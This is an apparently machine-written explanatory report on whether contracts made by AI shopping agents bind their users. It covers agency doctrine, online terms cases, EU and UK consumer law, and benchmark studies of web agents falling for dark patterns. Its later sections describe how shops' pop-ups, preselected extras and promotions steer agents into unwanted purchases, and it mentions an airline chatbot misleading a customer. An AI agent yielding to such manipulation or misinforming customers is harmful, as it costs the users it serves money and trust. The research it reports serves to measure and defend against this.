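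Toomey, who teaches contract law at Iowa, imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. This looks like a deal to an observer, so a strict objective theory would enforce it. Toomey finds that absurd for two reasons. Words may mean nothing unless someone intends to communicate with them, and on this view language models intend nothing. The usual justifications for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on promises, also depend on people having mental states. Toomey concludes that outward signs are only evidence of what people really agreed. Courts ignored Zehmer's claim that he was bluffing because people can easily invent such stories afterwards.

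Toomey's argument may not fully support that conclusion. Cohen's *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* distinguishes four objective theories, and the evidentiary theory is only one of them. The widget example counts against the theory that relies on manifested words and conduct, but there are other alternatives to that theory.

In *Agentic...Zombies?*, Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, mostly accepts Toomey's theory but thinks it has little bearing on the disputes that will reach the courts. Hoffman makes three points in reply.

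One argument is that legislatures have already decided the matter. Hoffman argues that UETA legally treats whatever the agent did as the user's act, and that E-SIGN has the same effect. This is a good reason to expect courts to hold users to their agents' contracts, but it doesn't show that the legislatures were right. It also slightly overstates the law. Section 14 of UETA establishes that a contract *may* be formed, and E-SIGN applies only if the agent's act is attributable to the user. Neither provision settles whether an act is attributable to the user when the agent disobeys.

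Hoffman also points to reliance. A supplier that has shipped widgets has spent money, regardless of whether the programs had any intent. The same is true of a seller that has shipped Ana's headphones. The argument is weaker for the warranty, which costs the seller little or nothing until Ana makes a claim.

The third and probably strongest point is about strategic denial. If "my agent did it" were a complete defence, users could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones. Ana could wait a week to see whether the headphones became cheaper before deciding whether her agent had acted for her. Companies could use the same excuse, and Hoffman expects they would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim more.

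In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a ticket and apply afterwards for the reduced bereavement fare. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy didn't allow this, and it argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

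*Moffatt* supports Hoffman on strategic denial but has little bearing on shopping agents. The tribunal found that the airline had carelessly misled a customer, and did not decide whether software can form a contract. It held the airline responsible for a chatbot the airline had put on its own site, while a consumer has much less control over another company's software. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

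Toomey and Hoffman disagree less about Ana than it may seem. Toomey's objection concerns output "entirely disconnected from subjective intent", and Ana did intend to buy headphones. Toomey also accepts that people can agree in advance to be bound by a program's output, which is how he explains algorithmic trading. But Ana never made such an agreement with the seller, and she didn't intend to buy a warranty.

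### Authorising the agent but not the purchase

Hoffman thinks most real disputes will be of this mixed kind, in which a person authorised the agent but not the particular transaction. In his main example, a company runs a purchasing agent over a weekend, and it completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause that makes the company cover the suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices without noticing anything wrong.

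Two doctrines developed for human agents could fill the gap. Courts that see software as a tool might apply them only by analogy.

#### Apparent authority

Under apparent authority, a deal binds the user if the seller reasonably believed that the agent was allowed to make it, and the belief came from something the user said or did. If a shop manager privately forbids discounts and an assistant gives one anyway, the customer can normally rely on it. Ana gave her agent a card and a delivery address, which suggests permission to buy. Her private limit doesn't count against a seller that couldn't have known about it. The same would apply to Proskauer's example of an agent told to find running shoes under $100 that buys a pair for £250.

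This doctrine fits some agent purchases badly. A seller that does not realise software is browsing its shop has no belief about an agent's authority, because it thinks Ana placed the order herself. A court would probably reach the same result by treating the agent as her tool.

Ana has a better argument about the warranty, because the seller ticked that box itself. If the seller's only reason to think she wanted the warranty is that her agent left the box ticked, then the seller's own design created that belief, not anything Ana did. No court is known to have ruled on this argument for a shopping agent, and a seller would answer that customers who leave a box ticked are usually taken to want what it offers.

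#### Ratification

Even if the agent had no authority, Ana can become bound by ratifying the purchase, which means accepting it after the fact. If she reads the confirmation email, sees $218 and keeps using the headphones, the seller can argue that she has accepted the deal without saying so. American law doesn't generally let someone ratify only the part of a transaction they like, so she couldn't keep the headphones and reject the warranty if both belonged to one contract. If the warranty came from another company under a separate contract, keeping the headphones would not by itself ratify the warranty.

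Ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts. Hoffman expects the company in his example to plead ignorance and to be told that it deliberately avoided finding out. That reply is reasonable against a business that keeps logs and could have checked them, but it would be much harsher on a consumer who skims one email. The free trial carries a greater risk of ratification for Ana, because each month she uses the service and lets the $12 charge go through makes it harder to deny that she accepted it.

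Some of these problems stem from poor records. Hoffman points out that a dispute could produce published terms, negotiated changes, the agents' logs and the platform's settings, with no standard way to decide which of them is the contract. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) reports that he proposes remedies in a paper with Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association. The association runs private arbitrations, so it has an interest in how such disputes are resolved, but the gap in the doctrine exists regardless.

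### Ana's headphones and the extra $18

The headphone purchase is the easy case. Ana asked for headphones and set a maximum price, and the agent found a pair below it for $189. The contract binds her whether a court calls the agent a tool or applies agency rules, even though other buyers saw a price of $165.

The $18 is harder because it doesn't correspond to anything in the order. A court would ask whether Ana is bound to buy the headphones, and then whether she is bound to buy the warranty, rather than hold her to the first $200 and release her from the rest. If she is bound to buy both, she owes the seller $218, and the limit matters mainly to any claim against her agent supplier.

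If she isn't bound to buy the warranty, the bill falls by $29 to $189. For that, she needs a court willing to consider the agent's authority, and she needs to object before she appears to have accepted the purchase. Even if "at most $200" covered only the headphones, she never asked for a warranty, so the exact meaning of the limit matters less than one might expect.

Of these contracts, she has the best chance of escaping the free trial. An instruction to buy one product is a weak basis for a monthly payment, and a company offering a free trial has usually spent little in reliance on it. A court that applied the tool account strictly could still hold her to the trial contract, as if she had clicked the button herself. The rules for standard terms determine whether the arbitration clause forms part of any of these contracts. Even if a purchase is binding, she may be able to cancel it or undo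 it for mistake.

Ana would have a stronger case if the seller had known her limits before the sale, because it could not claim it reasonably believed the agent was free to exceed them. With AP2's signed mandates, the seller sees which items she allowed but may never see her $200 cap.

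## Do standard terms bind a person who never saw them?

In the United States, a seller's standard terms can bind a buyer who never read them if the seller gave fair notice of the terms and the buyer did something that counts as agreeing. Courts developed this rule for people looking at screens, and it is hard to apply to software. In the EU and the UK, unfair terms don't bind a consumer whether or not anyone read them. Ana's arbitration clause could therefore bind her in Ohio but not in Germany or England.

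The statutes on electronic agents leave this question open. Proskauer points out that UETA, according to its preface, is not a general contracting statute. Even if the agent's click counts as Ana's own, a court still has to decide what she agreed to.

### Notice and assent on American websites

Hardly anyone reads online terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 people shopping for software and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence, a result cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). Courts can still enforce terms that a user never read. They ask whether a sensible user would have noticed that there were terms.

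The answer depends on how the site presents them. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, described four designs:

- Under a browsewrap, the terms treat mere use of the site as acceptance. Courts consistently decline to enforce these.
- Under a clickwrap, the user ticks a box or clicks a button to say that she agrees. Courts routinely enforce these.
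- Under a scrollwrap, the user has to scroll through the whole text before she can agree. This gives the strongest notice.
- Under a sign-in wrap, a short notice with a link tells the user that some other step, such as signing up, also accepts the terms. Results vary.

In two leading browsewrap cases, the sites gave users little notice of their terms, and the courts refused to send the disputes to arbitration. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded free software from a page that mentioned the licence only below the download button, where they had to scroll to find it. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the bookseller put a link to its terms at the bottom of every page.

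For sign-in wraps, the Ninth Circuit uses a two-part test. The site must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must take an action that unambiguously shows assent. The seller has to prove both.

*Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) shows how each part can fail. Users paid $1 to $5 to ask an expert a question, and the company then enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. One user's payment page failed the first part because the notice was in small grey text on a grey background. Other pages failed the second part. They had a pre-ticked box beside "I agree", above a button marked "Connect now", but nothing explained that clicking the button would accept the terms. The court added that it might have decided differently if users had ticked the box themselves.

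ClassPass, which sells access to gyms, also lost because of its wording. Its notice said that people agreed to the terms "by signing up", but the button read "Continue". In *Plata v. Lands' End, Inc.* (2025), the link to the terms was broken when the customer bought his clothes, and the court found no contract on those terms.

The closest case to Ana's is *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc* (2026), although the decision is not binding precedent. Two customers bought alarm equipment online and started a trial of the company's monitoring service. At checkout, the "Place order" button was about twice the size of the notice of the terms. The notice was grey, and white space separated it from the button. A warning that the site would save the customer's card was much easier to see. The Ninth Circuit held that the customers had not agreed to arbitrate by buying the equipment.

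One of them still ended up in arbitration. He had also completed a later form for the monitoring service, and both sides accepted that this form created an arbitration agreement. Its terms let the arbitrator decide which disputes the agreement covered, so the court sent all his claims to arbitration. If one company sold Ana both the headphones and the trial, a valid acceptance of the trial's terms could likewise send her warranty complaint to arbitration.

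Sellers can't easily predict these results. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses a California district court that enforced terms presented on a different ClassPass sign-up screen. Judge Nelson, who wrote the *Godun* decision, also wrote a separate opinion criticising his own court for coming close to requiring particular wording. He prefers the approach of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, which has accepted a bare "I agree" notice when the context made its meaning clear.

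Terms that arrive later are a weaker basis for a contract. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, describes a Ninth Circuit case in which a company had emailed an arbitration agreement but could prove only that the emails were delivered, which wasn't enough. An agent that manages Ana's inbox could make this kind of evidence less reliable, because the sender's records might show that someone opened the message and followed the link even if Ana never saw the terms.

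### What counts as notice to software?

Much of this case law is about layout. Grey text matters because people overlook it, but it doesn't hinder an agent that reads the page's code.

A court could ignore the agent and keep judging the page by what a prudent human visitor would have noticed. SimpliSafe's terms would then not bind Ana either, and she would be no worse off for using an agent. Or the court could ask what the agent processed. Then a seller could hide its terms from people and still bind anyone whose software found them. But if the agent's supplier compressed the page and dropped the notice, the terms would not bind the buyer, even if the notice was in large black type. The seller would lose because of an engineering choice it couldn't see.

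Judging the page seems fairer to both sides, and it fits the "reasonably prudent Internet user" test. But it doesn't address a seller's claim that Ana had actual notice through her agent, and under California law actual notice can replace conspicuous notice.

#### Does the agent's knowledge count as Ana's?

Under the rule of imputed knowledge in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a principal is treated as knowing what her human agent knows, or has reason to know, if the fact matters to the agent's duties. A buyer whose assistant reads the contract therefore can't object that she didn't read it herself. Without this rule, people could stay deliberately ignorant by sending someone else.

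Suppose Ana's agent opened the terms and the arbitration clause became part of the model's prompt. The seller would argue that accepting terms is part of buying headphones, so the clause was relevant to the agent's task and the agent's knowledge of it counts as Ana's. If the agent never opened the link, the seller could still argue that the agent had reason to know of the clause because the link was there.

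There is an exception for an agent that acts against its principal's interests, as a program might by steering purchases to its supplier's partners. The exception generally doesn't apply against an outsider who dealt in good faith, so it would not help Ana much against an innocent seller.

Ana's better answer is that the *Restatement* treats programs as tools. Tools aren't ordinarily said to know things, so a court would have to extend the rule to programs by analogy. If it did, it should probably also extend the agent's duties, including the duty to pass important facts on to the principal, so that Ana would have the protections of having an agent as well as the burdens.

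Earlier cases about automated visitors leave the question open. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software queried Register.com's database every day, and each reply came with terms of use. The court held Verio to those terms, but Verio admitted that its staff knew about them. In *Internet Archive v. Shell* (2007), a website owner claimed that the Internet Archive's program had accepted her terms by copying her pages. The Internet Archive replied that no human had seen the terms. The judge allowed the contract claim to continue, but the parties settled before the court decided it.

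#### Which act is the agreement?

*Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) lists several events that a court might treat as acceptance, including the user's first instruction, a standing permission, the agent's click and the approval of a payment. These events prove different things. If Ana approves an order on a screen showing the items, total and card, she has agreed to pay, but her approval is weak evidence that she agreed to seller's terms that appeared only on a page the agent visited.

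Purchases through a checkout protocol have no page to judge. The seller may send a link to its terms along with the price and delivery data. If the seller's security system stops the agent from opening that link, the reasoning in *Plata* suggests that the terms should not bind Ana.

### What must the seller say before the sale?

Duties to inform buyers go further than contract law's notice requirement. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires sellers to tell buyers the total price, the length of the contract and how to end it, among other things, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The United States has no general equivalent, though a 2010 federal law requires sellers to disclose the main terms of a renewing subscription clearly before taking the buyer's card details.

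Article 8(2) of the EU directive requires the order button to carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If the button doesn't, the contract does not bind the consumer.

The EU Court of Justice applied this strictly in a case about a German tenant. SCL's *CJEU considers status of order button* explains that he used a website to hire a debt recovery firm to reclaim excess rent. The firm would take a third of the annual rent saved, but only if it succeeded. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of online order* reports that the duty applied even though he might never owe anything. A button marked "Start free trial" could be vulnerable for the same reason, since Ana owes $12 a month only if she doesn't cancel in time.

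#### Is telling the agent enough?

EU law requires the consumer to acknowledge the payment obligation explicitly. According to *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026), it is unclear whether an agent can do this for her. The argument for accepting the agent's click is that people have always been able to buy through a representative. CMS makes a similar comparison for the UK, to a consumer who asks an assistant or relative to buy something online with her card. Nobody would expect the shop to show the order button to the consumer herself.

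The case against rests on the button's purpose, which is to make a person pause before she commits her money. A pause serves no purpose when software does the clicking. If the agent's click is enough, nobody sees the warning. If it isn't, every purchase in the EU without a human confirmation could leave the seller with a contract that doesn't bind the buyer. Sellers often can't tell that a visitor is software.

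The difficulty is greater under a checkout protocol, where there is no button to label. Busch says it is structurally impossible to comply with rules about screens there, and suggests that lawmakers may need equivalents that work in the data that programs exchange.

UK sellers have similar duties. They must give the main product details and total price directly before the order, and their order button must mention payment. CMS suggests that retailers might be able to give this information only to the agent, if the agent is truly the consumer's own. The duties formally fall on the retailer, but the firm says an agent's supplier might commit an unfair commercial practice if the agent's design prevents the retailer from meeting them.

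The European Law Institute's *Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* takes the position that duties to inform consumers continue to apply when a consumer uses a digital assistant. This is safer than relaxing the duties on the grounds that an agent can gather facts from reviews and comparison sites. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) warns that relaxing them would shift significant risk to consumers, who would then depend on how well their agents find information. The institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, adopted model rules on digital assistants in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them.

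Keeping sellers' disclosure duties makes sense even if an agent's click is enough to bind the person it acts for. For example, an agent can compare a $218 total with a $200 limit only if the seller supplies the total.

### Unfair terms that nobody read

European law relies less on notice because it also controls what the terms contain. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally stays in force.

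In *Aziz* (2013), the EU Court of Justice asked whether a seller dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations. A judge can answer that question without knowing whether Ana, her agent or anyone else opened the document. Judges must also consider fairness on their own initiative, which helps consumers who don't know they have grounds to object.

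A court can't use this control to review the price or the main subject of the contract if the wording is plain and intelligible, so it wouldn't reduce Ana's $189 to $165. The directive also covers only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. That exclusion has rarely mattered to people buying headphones, but it could if their agents haggle. If Ana's agent accepted an arbitration clause in exchange for a longer returns period, the seller might argue that the directive doesn't cover the clause because they had negotiated it.

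Part 2 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses nearly the same fairness test as the directive and has a similar exception for price terms that are transparent and prominent. Unlike the directive, it also covers negotiated terms, so a British consumer would keep this protection even if her agent bargained over terms.

Under the narrower American doctrine of unconscionability, courts generally look for both a procedural problem, such as hidden terms or no real choice, and a substantive one, meaning lopsided terms. Sellers usually answer the procedural complaint by saying the buyer could have read the terms and shopped elsewhere. Patel thinks this answer is weaker when an agent went through the checkout, because the user was never on the page. But he expects courts to remain reluctant to find terms unconscionable, since an agent's click doesn't make them any harsher.

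#### Ana's arbitration clause in Ohio, Germany and England

Suppose Ana lives in each of these places in turn and buys from a shop based there.

In Ohio, she would first argue that she never agreed to the clause. Ninth Circuit decisions don't bind Ohio courts, but federal appeals courts generally find little difference between the states on how online contracts form. If the court treats the agent's click as hers, a clear notice beside a matching button would probably be enough to show agreement. She would then need to show that the clause is unconscionable, which requires both procedural and substantive unfairness under the Ohio Supreme Court's decision in *Taylor Building v. Benfield* (2008). Her absence from the page helps show procedural unfairness. To show substantive unfairness, she would need something like heavy fees or a distant hearing.

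A court would probably uphold an ordinary arbitration clause. Federal law requires courts to enforce valid arbitration agreements, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the US Supreme Court held that this law overrides a California rule against clauses that ban class actions. Such a ban may harm Ana more than losing the right to go before a judge, because few people would bring a case alone over a $29 warranty, even if the seller had added it to thousands of orders.

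In Germany, the arbitration clause would be invalid whether or not it was fair. Under the German Code of Civil Procedure, an arbitration agreement with a consumer must be in a document that both parties have signed by hand or with a qualified electronic signature, which is tied to a verified person. The document may not contain anything unrelated to the arbitration unless it is notarised. Clicking to accept general terms doesn't meet these requirements, whether a person or an AI agent does it.

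In England, the Arbitration Act 1996 makes an arbitration clause automatically unfair to a consumer if the claim is for £5,000 or less. Ana's whole order cost $218, so she could go to the small claims court. For a larger claim, a judge would apply the general fairness test.

In Germany and England, then, she can defeat the clause without arguing about what her agent read. In Ohio, that could decide the case.

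### Does an agent make the duty to read real?

American courts hold people to terms they have accepted even if they chose not to read them, a rule lawyers call the duty to read. Until now, people have rarely fulfilled this duty. *Demo* (2025) cites an estimate by McDonald and Cranor that an American would need 201 hours a year to read every policy she encounters online. It also cites research in which 93% of users accepted terms containing deliberately unreasonable clauses.

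An agent removes the excuse that reading the terms takes too long. *Anumati* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to record consent, notes that they can go through a policy clause by clause and leave a record for the user or a regulator to inspect. A seller could argue that a buyer with such a tool has less excuse for not knowing the terms than any buyer before her. The seller could also cite Barnes's *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, which points out that contract law often binds people who knew they were missing information and went ahead anyway. The seller could say this applies to Ana, who surely knows that online shops have terms.

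This argument is too quick, because Ana's agent may not have read the terms even though it could have. An agent told to buy headphones may never open them, and the agent's supplier decides whether it does. Even if it reads every line, Ana won't know what is in them unless it tells her. This report later discusses what an agent should flag.

Reading would matter more if agents also rejected bad terms. Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, imagine software that briefly interviews a user about her preferences and then declines privacy terms she would object to. If Ana's shopping agent worked this way, it could choose another shop because of an arbitration clause, and sellers could start losing sales over their small print. But Pasquale and Carter expect companies to respond by promoting agents that accept almost anything.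 The law could then treat a user who picked one of those agents as if she had read the terms carefully, even though the agent had accepted terms she would object to.

The law professors Robin Kar and Margaret Jane Radin take the opposing view, calling most unread boilerplate "pseudo-contract" because one side creates the obligations without any actual agreement. The University of Illinois News Bureau quotes Kar as saying that people wrongly assume that clicking "I agree" makes all the text part of a contract. Kar and Yu (2025) explain Kar and Radin's alternative test in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*. Text becomes part of the contract only if the parties communicated cooperatively enough to share an understanding of it.

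Ana and the seller share an understanding about the headphones, the price and delivery, but not about arbitration. An agent that accepts a hundred sets of terms in an afternoon doesn't change this, because it only speeds up the clicking.

This describes what happened to Ana more convincingly than the idea that she read the terms through her agent, but it is much weaker as a prediction of what an American court would do. *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms* (Boyack, 2026) traces how American law moved from early suspicion of standard terms towards accepting them easily. The test could also be hard to apply. Ana probably expects the shop to have some returns policy without knowing what it is, and it is difficult to say how much of that policy she and the seller share.

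The two arguments differ less if the agent reports back. If it tells Ana in plain words that she would give up her right to go to court, and she tells it to continue, she can hardly say that nobody communicated the clause to her. A court would have good reason to hold her to it, subject to the rules on unfair terms.

All this depends on the agent recognising troublesome clauses. Pasquale and Carter cite a result from CLAUDETTE, a project published in 2019 by Lippi and colleagues, who trained software on fifty consumer contracts to classify sentences. The software detected about 80% of the potentially unfair clauses. At that rate, it would miss one clause on average in a document with five, and that one might be the arbitration clause. The detection rate also doesn't measure how often the software raised a false alarm.

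CLAUDETTE predates today's language models, which are far better at interpreting text, so 80% is a poor guide to what Ana's agent could do. In August 2025, *Demo* introduced TOSense, a browser extension that uses a language model to answer questions about a site's terms. Its developers also built an automatic test of its reliability that doesn't require people to label the terms by hand. Such a test can check whether an answer matches the document, but it is less suited to showing whether a lawyer would call the clause unfair. The correct answer to that question for Ana's clause would differ between Ohio and England, despite identical wording.

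## Do dark patterns and sales tricks work on AI agents?

Many dark patterns and sales tricks work on AI agents. In one study that compared agents with human shoppers, agents fell for dark patterns about as often as people did, and in another they fell for them about twice as often. A leading 2026 model hardly reacted to countdowns and badges, but it still tended to buy what the shop put at the top of the page.

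A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or manipulates users into choices that benefit the designer. Legal or not, a shopping agent will encounter many of them. In a 2024 review cited by Ersoy and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer agencies abroad found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined.

### Five classes of dark pattern

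Ersoy and colleagues use an academic scheme with five classes:

- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. For example, a shop puts the button for declining a free trial behind a "more options" menu.
- Sneaking hides or delays information that would change the buyer's mind. A warranty appears in the cart although the buyer never added it.
- Interface interference makes some choices more prominent than others. A sponsored pair of headphones stays at the top of the list even when the buyer sorts by price.
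- Forced action requires an extra step before the buyer can continue, such as creating an account to see the delivery cost.
- Social engineering presents information in a way that pushes the buyer towards a choice. Examples are a countdown timer and a decline button that reads "I don't want benefits".

One design can belong to several classes. The free-trial pop-up in the researchers' test shop belongs to all of them except sneaking.

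Shaming and tedium should have little effect on AI agents, because software doesn't feel embarrassed about refusing a discount or get tired of closing pop-ups. Sneaking should still work on any agent that doesn't check the cart. Interface interference should work on an agent that takes the first suitable result, and forced action on one that clicks whatever leads to the next page. The effect of countdown timers and low-stock warnings is harder to predict. Software has no fear of missing out, but the words "only 2 left" still enter the prompt, and the model may treat them as a reason to buy.

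The experiments support much of this, with one large exception. Obstruction works very well on agents.

### The Purdue experiments

Ersoy and colleagues, most of them at Purdue University, built four test websites: a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal. They added 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off separately. They ran six agents three times through each of 88 set-ups with a single pattern active. One pattern, for instance, put a warranty in the cart, and an agent fell for it if it went to the checkout without removing the warranty.

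When running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agents fell for a single pattern 41% of the time on average. Obstruction worked best, at 52%, followed by social engineering (48%), forced action (44%), interface interference (42%) and sneaking (34%). The sneaking figure may be too low, because the warranty trick only counts if the agent reaches the checkout, and some agents rarely did.

The average covers rates that ranged from 12% to 72% across agents, and the agents that were better at their tasks tended to be easier to trick. Skyvern and BrowserUse, two commercial agents, completed 72% and 76% of the tasks on sites without dark patterns. When a dark pattern was present, they fell for it 72% and 69% of the time. WebArena, an academic agent, completed only 31% of the tasks on sites without dark patterns and fell for 15% of the patterns.

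That doesn't make WebArena the safer choice. The researchers watched 50 recordings in which the weaker agents avoided a trick but failed the task. In most of them, the agent got stuck in a loop or gave up before the trick could take effect. A third commercial agent, DoBrowser, completed 73% of the clean tasks but fell for 46% of the patterns, so an agent can be competent and still fall for fewer tricks than Skyvern.

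Three of the agents could also run on other models. Their susceptibility averaged 51% with GPT-4o, 54% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-4o produced both the highest rate, in Skyvern, and the lowest, in Agent-E, so an agent supplier can't judge how susceptible its product is from the model alone.

#### Vision and combined patterns

In a test of three agents, all three completed fewer tasks when given screenshots as well as the page's code. Two of them also fell for more tricks, even though dark patterns are largely visual.

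Agents also completed fewer tasks when a page had more dark patterns, and some fell for tricks that hadn't worked alone. BrowserUse ignored a donation advert when a news site showed it by itself. When the site also opened three pop-up windows during the task, the agent started clicking on things behind them, including "donate now". It was working from the page's code, where an open pop-up doesn't cover anything. Real shops often combine tricks, as Ana's did with its warranty and free trial, so the single-pattern average may understate the risk.

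### Do agents do worse than people?

The Purdue study had no human participants. Two others did, and they disagree.

In *DECEPTICON* (2025), Cuvin, Zhu and Yang tested agents on 700 tasks, 600 on websites they generated with AI and 100 on saved copies of real sites. They also tested 200 people without telling them about the dark patterns. On the generated sites, agents fell for the dark patterns in 60% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent and model, compared with 31% for people. On the saved sites, the rates were 55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people. Agents completed almost every generated task when the dark patterns were removed, so the tasks weren't too hard for them.

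The gap between people and agents was widest for two kinds of trick. Obstruction worked on people 44% of the time and on agents 86% to 100% of the time. Popularity claims, such as testimonials and notices about other buyers, worked on people 18% of the time and on agents 60% to 94% of the time.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) found no clear difference between people and AI agents in how often they avoided dark patterns. They used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live websites, including those of Amazon, Target and IKEA, and wrote 313 tasks in which users would encounter them. Twenty-nine people tried 10 to 20 tasks each, and all but four believed the inserted designs came from the sites themselves. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the five agents avoided between 62% and 68%.

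#### Why the two studies disagree

The way the researchers made the tricks probably explains part of this. Cuvin and colleagues had an agent try each generated site and used its results to make the dark pattern harder, though they limited this to one round. No human tester did the same, so the process may have favoured tricks that work on software.

The tasks also differ. Agents in SusBench avoided fake popularity claims more than 90% of the time, almost the reverse of the DECEPTICON result. In SusBench, the claim might appear above a "Start free trial" button while the agent was trying to buy something else, and the agent could decline the trial. Some DECEPTICON tasks asked for the "best" product, and an agent with little other information might take popularity as evidence of quality.

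Both studies suggest that Ana might have kept the warranty even if she had done the shopping herself. Guo and colleagues found that people missed preselected options 56% of the time. Cuvin and colleagues found a similar figure, 55%, for sneaking, which they define to include preselected extras. The agents in SusBench missed preselected options between 63% and 87% of the time.

Shaming messages didn't work well on people or agents. In SusBench, people avoided 85% of them, and agents avoided 83% to 97%. Several participants said they closed pop-ups by reflex without reading them. That habit protects people from obvious tricks but not from ones that are easy to miss, such as a pre-ticked box.

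#### What the agent sees

SusBench also helps explain why vision had mixed effects at Purdue. The two agents that saw only screenshots avoided 84% of adverts disguised as ordinary buttons, but only 66% of pop-up adverts. The other three were versions of Browser Use, which combines screenshots with page code. They avoided at least 93% of the pop-ups, probably because the code revealed close buttons that were hard to see. But they avoided only 45% to 69% of the disguised adverts. In some cases, the software had drawn a box around the fake button and left the word "Advertisement" outside it.

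One of the screenshot agents, from OpenAI, often stopped to ask for confirmation. Guo and colleagues had another model answer in place of the user, and it approved the requests. A real user might have refused, so the test may understate how well the agent does when someone is watching.

### What newer models changed

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested some models from late 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They put seven kinds of trick in a test shop and gave each agent 45 shopping tasks.

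GPT-5.1 ignored almost every pop-up and banner but did badly at the checkout, where the shop either added a donation to the cart or overstated the total by 20%. With only a brief warning that websites might not be trustworthy, GPT-5.1 and the other four models never caught either trick in the runs that reached the checkout. A 20% overcharge on Ana's $189 headphones would be almost $38.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same trouble at the checkout and was much worse with pop-ups. It clicked 62% of the ordinary ones and every one that another AI had written to match the user's request. A seller could write such pop-ups too, for instance by using what the visitor typed into the search box.

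#### Tests of 2026 models

In *CAVEAT*, the most useful test of 2026 models, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine marketplaces modelled on real ones. They used only truthful sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and discount labels. Each task had one best product, which met all the user's requirements and beat every qualifying alternative on each stated preference, but the marketplace promoted other products.

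Models from five families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without the promotion and in 17.3% with it. The rate for the strongest model in that comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026, dropped from 91% to 54%.

Li and colleagues also switched on one technique at a time in their general store, using GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning.

| Technique in use | Runs in which the agent bought the best product |
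|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sponsored listings near the top | 63% |
| Ranking that favours the shop's choices | 75% |
| Part of the price shown late | 83% |
| Preselected extras and bundles | 90% |
| Discount labels and reference prices | 93% |
| Extra steps for some choices | 95% |
| Badges and prominent reviews | 97% |
| Low-stock and popularity notices | 98% |
| All eight together | 52% |

Each row covers 60 runs, so the measured effect of low-stock notices is a difference of one purchase. Such pressure seems to have little effect on this model, while control over what it sees first has a large one. Obstruction also had much less effect here than in the 2025 tests, though the extra steps were milder than some of the barriers used then.

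The 90% for preselected extras is less reassuring than it looks for someone like Ana, because an order passes if it contains the right product in a form that meets the request. An order with the right headphones and an unwanted warranty might therefore pass, as long as the warranty broke none of the stated requirements.

#### Are more capable models safer?

In 2025, Cuvin and colleagues concluded that more capable models were easier to manipulate. Across four sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, susceptibility rose from 39% for the smallest to 74% for the largest. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also more susceptible when it could reason for longer. With a short reasoning limit, it closed a pop-up urging it to buy "Air Fryer B" and chose another air fryer. With a long limit, it closed the pop-up but later recalled the pop-up as a possible sign of quality and bought Air Fryer B.

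The 2026 tests suggest the opposite. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), which tests personal agents on manipulative platforms, found that larger models were more faithful to their users. In the CAVEAT store, with all eight techniques active, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 52% of the time with little reasoning and 90% with a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, never bought it with little reasoning.

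Some of this reversal comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Cuvin and colleagues counted how often a trick worked, so a model too weak to reach the trick looked safe. The smallest Qwen model completed only 12% of its tasks. Li and colleagues counted correct purchases, so a weak model scored badly whether or not the shop had misled it. The gain from extra reasoning is harder to explain this way, because GPT-5.6 Sol already got every purchase right in the same store without the promotion. More reasoning seems to help at least that model resist the promotion.

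More reasoning doesn't always help. In a larger version of the store, with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol with a lot of reasoning bought the best product in 90% of runs without promotion. With promotion, it stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and bought an acceptable product instead. The best product was on a later page with or without promotion, so the model could find it when the shop wasn't offering attractive alternatives.

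### Influence without deception

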